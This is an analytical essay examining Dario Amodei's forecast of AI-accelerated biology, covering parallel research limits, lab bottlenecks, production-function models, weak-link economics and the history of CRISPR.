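If projects take five years and the number started each year immediately rises tenfold, the first five years produce almost no gain, because the only projects that finish are those people had already begun. The next five years produce 50 ordinary years' worth of results, bringing the ten-year total to 55. The table also gives results for shorter projects, with the same tenfold increase in starts.

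| Length of each project | Progress after 5 years | Progress after 10 years | Dependent generations in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 ordinary years | 91 ordinary years | 10 |
| 3 years | 23 ordinary years | 73 ordinary years | 3 |
| 5 years | 5 ordinary years | 55 ordinary years | 2 |

All three project lengths give more than 50 years of progress in ten years, which fits Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years fairly well, but none gives 50 years of progress in five. With three-year projects, the AI would have to start almost 24 times as many projects to reach 50 years of progress in that time. If projects take one year and the AI starts 100 times as many, the first year still brings only one ordinary year's worth of discoveries, but ten years bring about 900 years' worth, which is close to what Amodei says he is open to.

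The last column is less encouraging, because ten years of five-year projects leave room for only two generations of discoveries, with the second depending on the first, however many copies there are. A century of ordinary science, with ten-year projects, has room for ten. So "55 years of progress" would be correct as a count of discoveries, but the result would look quite different from 55 years of history. It would answer many questions that scientists could already ask, but few that only the new discoveries had raised.

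### Who would supply the laboratories

Ten times as many projects would need roughly ten times as many benches, animals, microscopes and reagents, and new copies of an AI provide none of these. Amodei says that powerful AI could in theory design its own equipment, but somebody would still have to pay for it, build it and find room for it.

Some of the capacity might already exist. A microscope that people use only during a 40-hour week is idle for the other 128 hours, so running it day and night could in principle produce about four times as many results. But many machines already run overnight, and a shortage of animals or trained staff would remain. Amodei would probably reply that major discoveries have often come from small, cheap projects, so laboratories might not need to grow tenfold.

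Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts. It says this would create strong incentives, and additional resources, to overcome the physical bottlenecks. Robots are one way to do so. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, output would grow tenfold in about 20 months. But a robot can only replace the technician, and a laboratory also needs sterile rooms, instruments and a supply of living material.

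Building laboratories adds to the delay in the illustration. If the new laboratories take two years to open and each project then takes five, ten years bring 37 ordinary years' worth of discoveries instead of 55. Each further year of construction lowers the total by nine. If laboratory capacity only triples, the total is 20 even with no construction delay. The assumption about laboratories therefore affects the result far more than whether the copies think 10 or 100 times faster than people.

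### Whether the copies would add up

Even with enough laboratories, a million copies would be useful only if they did different things. Research teams that pursue the same idea make only one discovery between them, unlike identical factories, which each add to output. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The usual models of economic growth allow for diminishing returns to research, but they still assume that technology can advance arbitrarily fast given enough researchers.

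Trammell finds it implausible that enough of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. He therefore adds another input to the models, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Progress in the models then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools for using them all at once.

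Trammell thinks that moving from human to AI researchers could produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together, because new copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experimental records. After that, progress might depend on how quickly the tools for coordination improve. He mainly discusses research on AI itself, where the experiments are computations. In biology, researchers would have to wait longer for results.

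*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that small teams of AI agents get steadily better as they grow on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, reaching 89 per cent with five agents. When a task requires a long series of actions in an environment that responds to them, the result depends largely on coordination overhead and the spread of errors from one agent to another. The paper describes a "coordination tax" on teams, whose members have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it, whereas a single agent has the whole problem in view. Laboratory research resembles these long tasks much more than the short programming problems.

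A team can also become too large. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of teams of agents that all ran on the same model, using questions in abstract algebra, formal logic and philosophy. The researchers counted teamwork as a success only if teams of at least two different sizes matched or beat a single agent, so that one lucky result wouldn't be enough. Teams running on small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, consistently failed this test and got worse as they grew. With two larger models, of 70 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose to a peak as teams grew and then fell, sharply on reasoning tasks and more gently on knowledge questions.

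These were weak models by the standards of late 2026. The larger ones did better, which suggests that more capable models may work together better, and that would help Amodei's case. The copies he describes would also spend much of their time on unrelated projects, where they would hardly need to coordinate. The results are more worrying for a single hard problem, such as the cause of Alzheimer's, on which he might want 10,000 copies to work together.

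Copies may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, run by Hugging Face and Stanford. Two accurate models will agree on many correct answers, so the researchers measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The researchers found substantial correlation between the models' errors, and more of it among the more accurate models. The errors of copies of one model would presumably be even more correlated.

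To see how much this could matter, suppose that n copies each estimate the same quantity and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is r. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between copies' errors is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten copies provide about as much information as five independent estimates, 100 copies about as much as nine, and a million about as much as ten. This calculation applies when copies judge the same question, such as whether a protein is a promising drug target. Copies working on different diseases don't duplicate each other's work in this way, but they might all overlook the same kind of explanation.

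We can't tell from exam answers whether models would also propose the same experiments. Trammell thinks the lack of variety is currently a severe limitation. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because artificial networks are much easier to change than human brains. Amodei's definition already allows for groups of copies with extra training in particular tasks, but specialists in different tasks could still share the same biases.

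Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined task, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then test how far better coordination tools raise that size.

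## Marginal returns to intelligence and the factors that limit them

At some point, research needs other things more than it needs extra copies of an AI or a smarter one. Amodei compares this to an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. Similarly, extra copies of an AI add little if they have to wait for experiments to finish. Economists call the gain from a little more of one input, with the others fixed, its marginal return, and they usually ask about land, labour or capital. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, that is, how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

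How much greater intelligence helps depends on the task as well as on the AI. Amodei says people aren't used to thinking about intelligence this way, and that the closest economic research he knows of is on general-purpose technologies and the intangible investments that complement them.

### The five limiting factors

Amodei guesses that five factors limit what intelligence can do. One is the speed of the outside world. Faster thinking can't shorten delays such as waiting for cells to grow or for people to answer, so a project like curing a cancer may have a minimum length regardless of intelligence.

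The need for data also limits the returns to intelligence. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every week, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only three weeks.

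Constraints from humans include laws, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, all of which work well technically. The forecast assumes an aligned AI, which couldn't simply ignore such constraints, even inefficient ones.

The last factor is physical laws, the only one Amodei calls absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. But current technology can be so far from a physical limit that the limit doesn't matter in practice. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter calculated that an Nvidia chip uses roughly 10 million times the minimum energy for its operations, so chip designers have a lot of room to improve efficiency.

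Amodei's five limiting factors don't include the time people spend supervising the AI, presumably because he defines powerful AI as working unsupervised for weeks. If an AI needed a person's approval at every step, supervision would be a sixth factor, and possibly the most limiting.

### How intelligence could route around the limits

Amodei uses these factors to reject two extreme views. One is the "Singularity", in which a superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within seconds or days. He argues that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for biological experiments.

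The opposite view is that data or social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts either fully holds the view. He finds it implausible because he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. This is a reasonable intuition about groups of people, but he doesn't list the problems or estimate the speedup. His argument also relies on the AI being free to act, so it would be weaker for an AI that could only give advice.

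Amodei expects a messy mixture that varies by field and changes over time. Scientists might need live animals to learn something today, but an AI could develop a way to learn it from cells in a dish. It could also help build instruments that collect the missing data, or improve how trials work. He therefore imagines that other factors limit intelligence heavily at first, and that intelligence increasingly "routes around" them, although they may never disappear. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, but he gives no rate.

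### A production function with two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let I be intelligence, X everything else that research needs, and Y the rate of progress:

Y = [0.5·I^r + 0.5·X^r]^(1/r)

s = 1/(1 − r)

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily intelligence and experiments can replace each other. It is the percentage by which researchers would change the ratio of the two inputs if their relative price changed by 1 per cent. When s is zero, progress equals whichever input is smaller, as when each plane needs exactly one pilot. When s is between zero and one, intelligence can make up for part of a shortage of experiments, but never all of it.

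Set both inputs to 1 today, so that progress is also 1, then hold X fixed and let intelligence grow without limit. If s is below one, r is negative, so I^r shrinks to nothing and progress approaches a ceiling:

maximum Y = 2^(s/(1 − s))

| Elasticity s | Progress with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
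| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | About 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a project in which half the time goes to work that can be sped up. An elasticity of about 0.77 sets the ceiling at tenfold progress, which progress would approach but never reach. Even at 0.8, tenfold progress would take about 4,100 times as much intelligence.

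The formula also describes how marginal returns fall. At the start, 1 per cent more intelligence raises progress by half a per cent, whatever the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5 and intelligence has grown tenfold, another 1 per cent adds only about 0.09 per cent to progress, while 1 per cent more of everything else adds 0.91 per cent, so it would make far more sense to buy microscopes than more computing.

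I don't think anyone should use these figures as a forecast. The ceiling rises from twofold to sixteenfold as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 0.8, and it would be very hard to measure the elasticity of biological research that precisely. Small experiments wouldn't help much, because near the starting point every elasticity gives almost the same result. The equal weights are also arbitrary. A tenfold ceiling needs an elasticity of 0.66 if intelligence has a weight of 0.7, and 0.87 if the weight is 0.3.

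Holding X fixed is the assumption that matters most for Amodei's argument, because getting around the limits means making X grow. If the elasticity is only 0.5 and intelligence is unlimited, progress always runs at twice X. Ten years would then bring 20 ordinary years of progress if X never grew, 43 if it doubled every five years, and 79 if it doubled every three, ignoring the delay before projects finish. The forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress could therefore come true even if intelligence is a poor substitute for experiments, provided that laboratories, data and methods improve quickly enough.

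### Weak links

Economists who study automation have mostly found reasons to expect slower change than Amodei does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, which makes every task a "weak link". In their simplest example, an economy with infinite output of every task except one produces only as much as that one task allows.

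They build on work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), who modelled AI as the automation of more and more tasks. In that model, bottlenecks may restrain growth even when AI automates nearly every task, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost about 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Productivity here means output for a given quantity of inputs. Most of the growth therefore came from giving machines more tasks, and little came from improving machines on a fixed list of tasks.

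In the model's projections, growth speeds up slowly and explodes only once the last weak links are gone. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is obviously not a literal prediction.

These results are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated each year. They also say that the numbers may change, and some apparently have. In the March 2026 draft, machine productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), posted in February, gives at least 5 points, on a slightly different comparison.

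Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and the people who build AI. Different views on timing explain some of it too. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Charles Jones allows, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

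Much of this dispute about timing doesn't affect Amodei's forecast, because its 5 to 10 years begin only once AI can do nearly all the thinking. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A virtual biologist would make those decisions too, so this weak link would be gone from the start, but it would remain if AI left those decisions to people.

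The physical and social links would remain, and here the case that Amodei is too hopeful seems strongest to me. A new treatment has to get past every limit that applies to it. If an AI speeds up the design of a drug, finds better data and halves the number of animal experiments, whichever step nobody has improved still holds up the project. Amodei's point that smart people could solve hundreds of problems faster doesn't answer this, because the weak-link argument holds even if the thinking part of each problem goes faster.

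Greater intelligence might get around some limits by changing the list of tasks. If one route to a cure requires a ten-year study, a smarter researcher may find another that doesn't. Jones and Tonetti's model can include such discoveries even though its list of tasks is fixed, because they treat a new method as a better procedure for an old task. But they calibrate the model on past improvements, while critics who think Amodei is too cautious expect AI to find far better procedures than people ever have.

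### What smarter AI might get round

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks research could go faster than Amodei predicts. In *AI #86*, he writes that with enough time-saving measures, "you really can go extremely fast". He suggests that researchers could design alternative experiments that don't trigger ethical or regulatory restrictions, run more experiments in parallel, and stop protecting the integrity of the process at every step. They could also waste materials to gain speed, since a society with powerful AI would be rich and would badly want the results.

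Some of this depends more on what society permits than on intelligence. Wasting materials only requires money, and relaxing the checks on research would let more errors through unless the AI made fewer of them. But designing an experiment that avoids a restriction requires ingenuity, and here Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree mainly about how much ingenuity can achieve in ten years.

Mowshowitz also objects that AI probably wouldn't stay at roughly this level for five years or more while the rest of the world remained normal. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay agree, and one sees no argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans. That commenter expects that AIs could multiply the world's energy production more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if they surpassed top experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible. Such an increase would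 require a lot of construction, so the forecast assumes that the limits on building things are already gone.

One commenter makes a more modest point, which is harder to dismiss, by asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid each of Amodei's bottlenecks, when AI would put more intellectual labour into them than our civilisation has ever put into any topic. Amodei doesn't need to be confident of that, because he expects intelligence to find ways round the bottlenecks. But his forecast does assume that it won't find most of those ways very quickly, and he has no direct evidence for this, since nobody has tried putting a million researchers to work on making animal experiments unnecessary.

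*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a production function that has no ceiling at all. It combines cognitive labour C with the other inputs P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and other research inputs is exactly one, and those other inputs stay fixed, research effort grows with cognitive labour raised to the power of 0.7. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by about 25, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by nearly 16,000. The exponent comes from American data, in which labour makes up around 70 per cent of spending on research and development.

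However, spending data can't rule out the ceiling. If cognitive labour has a weight of 0.7 today but the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited intelligence raises research effort by a factor of only 3.3. The versions with and without a ceiling both fit the same 70 per cent, and they diverge only when cognitive labour becomes far more plentiful than it has ever been.

The better argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that new technology would cause an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth. More factories would mean more instruments, robots and laboratories, so X would grow whatever the elasticity. But there could be fixed lags of a few years before more research effort produces better technology, and those lags would take up a large part of Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

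Another LessWrong commenter suggests that Amodei may think that faster progress is possible but that an aligned AI would hold back from it. Amodei does say in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. If so, constraints from humans would limit progress even after AI had worked around the other constraints.

### AI that improves AI

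In another footnote, Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine because marginal returns to intelligence fall. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but factors other than intelligence would determine how fast the rest of science moved.

The two-input formula is consistent with Amodei's view as long as X is fixed. At an elasticity of 0.8, going from 100 to 1,000 times today's intelligence raises progress from 5.3 to 8.3 times the old rate. At 0.5, the same increase in intelligence adds about 1 per cent to progress. But if smarter AI is much better at finding ways round the limits, X grows faster too, and the gain could be far larger. So the footnote follows from Amodei's framework only if one more generation of AI doesn't find those ways round much faster.

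AI research has its own limiting factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for experiments and for training and running models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well thinking can replace computing power in this research. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments on the largest systems, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, meaning that thinking can barely replace computing power. If economists can't settle the figure for AI research, where companies keep detailed records of computing, I doubt anyone can state it with confidence for biology.

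These papers are about whether AI can keep making itself smarter, which Amodei grants in his footnote. They would affect his forecast mainly by showing that AI might stay near human-genius level for longer than his critics expect.

In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, Amodei argued that science doesn't need a supreme "machine God", because 100 million geniuses might do about as well. One reason he gave was that each copy could have slightly different training or try a different problem. He also said that at some level you just have to try things, and either comply with the laws on medicines or change them. He made an exception for games such as chess and Go, where the ceiling on intelligence is extremely high. This makes sense, because a computer can play a whole game without waiting for anything in the outside world.

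If experiments are the bottleneck, adding geniuses helps as little as making one of them smarter, and a million might do nearly as well as 100 million. Any advantage of the larger number has to come from diversity, but copies of one model may share many of their mistakes.

The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* cites the same interview in support of its title. But Amodei allowed that AI might surpass the genius level, and questioned how much more it would achieve there.

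### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All of this treats intelligence as something that can double or grow a hundredfold. In his essay, Amodei defines it as a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He notes that researchers disagree about whether a single general factor or a collection of separate abilities underlies these skills, and he leaves that debate for another time. But the framework can't avoid the debate entirely, because "marginal returns to intelligence" is only meaningful given some idea of what a little more intelligence is.

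Copies and hours of work are easy to count, but quality is much harder to measure. A hundred competent biologists do a hundred times as much routine analysis as one, but they may never have the idea that an exceptional biologist would have in an afternoon. Economists who estimated an elasticity from the number of researchers would learn little about the value of smarter ones.

Intelligence may also have a natural limit. A series of controversial posts in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually* compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller. On this view, intelligence is a conversion ratio, and gains become marginal once the ball is nearly round. Even so, according to the posts, people haven't reached this limit, and machines would have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. I find the limit plausible for drawing conclusions from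 a fixed set of data, since even a perfect reasoner can't extract information that the data don't contain. It's less clear that it applies to deciding which data to collect.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) replaces the single quantity with two. Efficiency is how much research work an AI does with a given amount of computing power, and capability determines how many kinds of research task it can do. Better technology improves both, but not necessarily at the same rate. The tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest.

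Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and people do no more of the remaining work than before. Even unlimited efficiency at those tasks then raises output at most tenfold. Extending the AI's abilities to 95 per cent of tasks raises the ceiling to twentyfold. If an AI is superb at analysing experiments but still needs a person to choose them, making it analyse faster would do very little, while making it competent at choosing experiments could speed up the whole project.

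## The case for ten times as many major discoveries in biology

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold. This depends on his view that biology has mostly been short of talented, creative people rather than money or laboratory time. His argument has five premises.

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Amodei says this is "arguably" true and gives examples: CRISPR, several kinds of microscopy, reading and writing genomes, optogenetics (making a neuron fire by shining light on it), mRNA vaccines, cell therapies such as CAR-T, and ideas such as the germ theory of disease.
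2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not random search. He offers this as an observation and names nobody.
3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. His evidence is the history of CRISPR, plus a profile of an inventor of mRNA vaccines whose work the scientific community was slow to support.
4. Successful projects often began small or as afterthoughts, without massive funding, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources. This is a generalisation without figures.
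5. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could work on them at the same time. He gives no count.

Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers would raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. From his experience as a biologist, he also suspects that scientists who were better at connecting what the field already knows could make hundreds of discoveries. He cites AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle in a narrow domain.

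Ten major discoveries a year would total 50 to 100 over the forecast's five to ten years. Amodei's "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts", 60 discoveries in all, falls within that range.

### Whether a few discoveries drive the rest

Many biologists would probably agree that tools matter this much. Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas. Markov Bio tells the field's recent history almost entirely through its tools in an essay on biomedical progress. It calls DNA sequencing a "metatool" because researchers have learned to translate many other measurements into DNA that a sequencing machine can read. For example, they can now measure which genes are active in each of millions of single cells.

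Major discoveries are hard to count. Sequencing is one entry on Amodei's list, but engineers improved it continuously for decades. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* reports that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. This progress could count as one discovery or several dozen, and the estimate of "one a year" depends on that choice.

The claim that major discoveries account for "more than half" of progress is also not enough to support the forecast. If they account for half and become ten times as frequent, while everything else continues at the old pace, overall progress speeds up only 5.5 times. That would bring 55 years of progress in ten years, but only about 27 in five. Amodei reaches a tenfold speedup by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries.

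Sequencing is a good test of this, and the result isn't encouraging. The price of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of more than 100,000 in 20 years. Basic research sped up, but Markov Bio finds no matching acceleration in medicine, which it describes as still stagnating on the whole. McCarty writes that biologists have become better at reading DNA than at understanding it. Amodei could reply that more intelligence would provide that understanding. That may be right, provided the sequences contain the information needed to work out how the parts function, and not just a list of them.

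### CRISPR from 1987 to 2013

CRISPR is the only discovery for which Amodei gives dates. He says that scientists had known since the 1980s that it was part of the bacterial immune system, and took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But for most of those years they knew of it only as a strange pattern in bacterial DNA and did not know that it had a role in immunity.

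Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka found the pattern in the gut bacterium *E. coli* while studying a nearby gene, and published it in 1987. The same short sequence appeared five times, separated by stretches of unrelated DNA that biologists now call spacers. In *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018) recall that reading this region took several months, whereas it now takes a day. They say hardly anyone could have predicted the pattern's function at the time, because biologists had sequenced too little DNA, especially from viruses and other mobile genetic elements.

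Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and spent the next decade on them. He and others proposed that the repeats regulated genes, helped divide up chromosomes or repaired DNA, but all of these guesses were wrong and, as he told Nautilus, "nothing worked."

Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* describes how Mojica found the answer in August 2003. He compared 4,500 spacers with all the DNA sequences in public databases. Only 88 resembled anything known, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids (small mobile pieces of DNA) related to the microbe that carried the spacer. Mojica realised that the spacers recorded past infections and protected the microbe against the same invaders. He had tried this search before and found nothing, so he had the right idea before the databases had grown enough for it to work.

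Two French groups published similar findings in 2005, the same year as Mojica. Philippe Horvath, who worked for a maker of bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese, had noticed by late 2004 that spacers were associated with resistance to viruses. Nobody had found the answer in the 16 years before Mojica's search, and then four groups came close to it within about two years. The most likely explanation is that enough sequenced DNA, which they all needed, had just become available.

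The next delay was a failure of judgement, as we would expect from Amodei's argument. Mojica needed 18 months to publish his result. *Nature* rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, and three more journals turned it down. One of the French groups also received four rejections.

In 2007 Horvath's team proved the idea. Science News' *CRISPR had a life before it became a gene-editing tool* explains that bacteria became resistant to a virus when the researchers inserted a matching spacer, and lost the resistance when the researchers removed it. In 2008 a Dutch group programmed the system with spacers of its own design. By 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna had reduced it to one protein and one RNA, and in 2013 researchers reported editing human and mouse cells. Biologists already had programmable tools for cutting DNA, such as TALENs, but according to ASBMB's *From bacterial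 immunity to scientific revolution* these were difficult to engineer. The value of a simpler tool should have been fairly obvious.

| Period | Step | What it mainly waited for |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to August 2003 | From the first repeats to the match with viruses | DNA sequences |
| August 2003 to February 2005 | Publishing the match | Recognition by journals |
| 2005 to 2007 | Proving that the system gives immunity | Experiments |
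| 2007 to 2013 | Working out the parts and editing mammalian cells | Experiments, and seeing the use |

If other scientists had accepted Mojica's result immediately, and better researchers had needed only two years of experiments to turn it into an editing tool, CRISPR gene editing would have arrived in late 2005 instead of early 2013. The two years are a guess, but on that assumption more talent would have saved about seven of the 25 years.

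Lander's institute was in a patent dispute over CRISPR when he published his history, so his account of who deserves credit for the last steps needs some caution. But Ishino and colleagues independently attribute the long wait before 2003 to a lack of sequence data, as he does.

Amodei could give two good replies. The first is that a researcher who suspected in 1995 that the spacers came from viruses could have sequenced some likely viruses instead of waiting for others to do it. People had little reason to spend years on this guess when other guesses looked just as good, but an AI with copies to spare could have pursued them all. The second is that sequencing is itself on his list of major discoveries, so more talent would have made it cheap sooner and brought CRISPR forward with it. But he would then be conceding that CRISPR had to wait for sequencing, which makes it a poor example of an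 independent discovery.

### Small projects and who chooses them

The CRISPR story closely fits Amodei's claim about small projects. Mojica turned to computer searches because his university had hardly any money or laboratory space for him. One of the French groups worked for the defence ministry and was learning to trace the sources of plague and anthrax. John van der Oost, who led the Dutch group, had won a large grant for a different project and used some of the money for CRISPR. Lander notes that van der Oost later praised the funding agency for letting researchers change their plans.

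These projects were cheap partly because other people had already paid for the sequences in the databases. Most of the money behind CRISPR came from outside Mojica's budget.

Probably no one would have assigned Mojica's project, either, because in 1993 the repeats had no known function or connection to medicine. An AI that chose its own methods but worked only on questions people gave it would probably never have spent ten years on them. If major discoveries often begin like this, a tenfold increase requires an AI with considerable freedom to choose its goals, and Amodei's definition is vague about that kind of autonomy.

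### Skill, luck and reputation

Some scientists contribute to more than one major discovery. Feng Zhang, for instance, helped develop optogenetics as a graduate student and later led one of the teams that first edited human cells with CRISPR, so he contributed to two entries on Amodei's list.

Luck alone would rarely produce such careers. Suppose 10,000 equally good laboratories made 50 major discoveries at random. The 50 discoveries form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the same laboratory, so we would expect only about 0.12 such pairs. Finding even a few therefore shows that laboratories differ.

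But scientists who make repeated discoveries could differ from others in resources as well as skill. A scientist with one famous discovery finds it easier to win grants, recruit the best students and get papers past editors, all of which make a second discovery more likely. The claim that successful projects are often poorly funded answers this objection better for first discoveries than for second ones, because a scientist is usually well known by the time of the second. Separating skill from reputation would require comparing people of similar talent who received different amounts of support, which Amodei doesn't do.

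The steps towards CRISPR came from a dozen or so scientists and their collaborators in twelve cities. Several of the early contributors were newcomers or worked in unfashionable fields. Perhaps they were exceptionally skilled and nobody had noticed, or perhaps many people try odd things and a few of those things turn out to matter.

Search may be becoming more important. In July 2026 Semafor reported that a new generation of drugs was about to reach the market that came from brute-force analysis of enormous datasets rather than from elegant hypotheses. This weakens Amodei's inference from skill, but not necessarily his forecast. Copies of an AI would be very good at searching, although they would still need datasets.

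### More researchers, but not more breakthroughs

Adding researchers has so far had disappointing results. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues (2020) found that research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, has fallen. The number of researchers has risen exponentially, while economic growth has stayed constant or slowed. They found the same pattern in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, where they measured progress by chip density, crop yields and life expectancy.

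This makes the tenfold figure more demanding than it looks, because Amodei's comparison is with what human biologists would have achieved over the next 50 to 100 years, and their number would presumably have kept growing. If it doubled every 12 years, as the number of scientific papers has, biologists would do as much work in the next 50 years as today's workforce would do in 294. If discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate, AI would have to do all of this work to reach the same point. Doing it in ten years would take about 29 times today's workforce, and in five years about 59 times.

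Still, copies of an AI might supply that much thinking, though the laboratories would be much harder to supply. Two million copies running around the clock at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 60 million people working eight-hour days. By comparison, McCarty puts the number of life scientists in the United States at more than 500,000.

Amodei can also reply that he is talking about exceptional researchers, while science has mostly expanded by hiring average ones. Suppose 1,000 exceptional scientists make all the major discoveries. If the profession grows from 10,000 people to 100,000 without adding any exceptional scientists, discoveries continue at the same rate and discoveries per scientist fall by 90 per cent. In that case, we couldn't infer from Bloom and colleagues' findings what another 1,000 exceptional people could do.

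This reply is weak because the number of exceptional scientists has probably grown too. Far more people around the world can become scientists now than in 1950, and some of them must be exceptional. Yet Park and colleagues, who used citation patterns to identify papers that changed the direction of their field, found that the number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant while the number of papers grew exponentially. Their measure has problems, since it doesn't count AlphaFold as a breakthrough. But if it is even roughly right, more talent alone has not raised the rate of major discoveries, and Amodei would have to explain why adding AI talent would raise it.

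One possible explanation is that biologists can no longer keep up with their own field. Each reads a tiny fraction of what the others publish, and the fraction shrinks every year. An AI that had read all of it might make connections that no number of specialists would make.

### Slow experiments and poor data

McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, replied to Amodei's essay within weeks. He shares Amodei's hope but thinks many of biology's bottlenecks are physical rather than computational. Inserting DNA into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. A human gene costs several hundred dollars to synthesise, so biologists run fewer experiments and test fewer ideas than they would like.

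The data are often poor as well. Hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still have no known function. Most methods give a snapshot of a cell and miss how it changes. When researchers deleted the important gene Akt1 in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal. McCarty doubts that biologists could use even a superintelligence to its full potential, given how few good datasets exist to train it.

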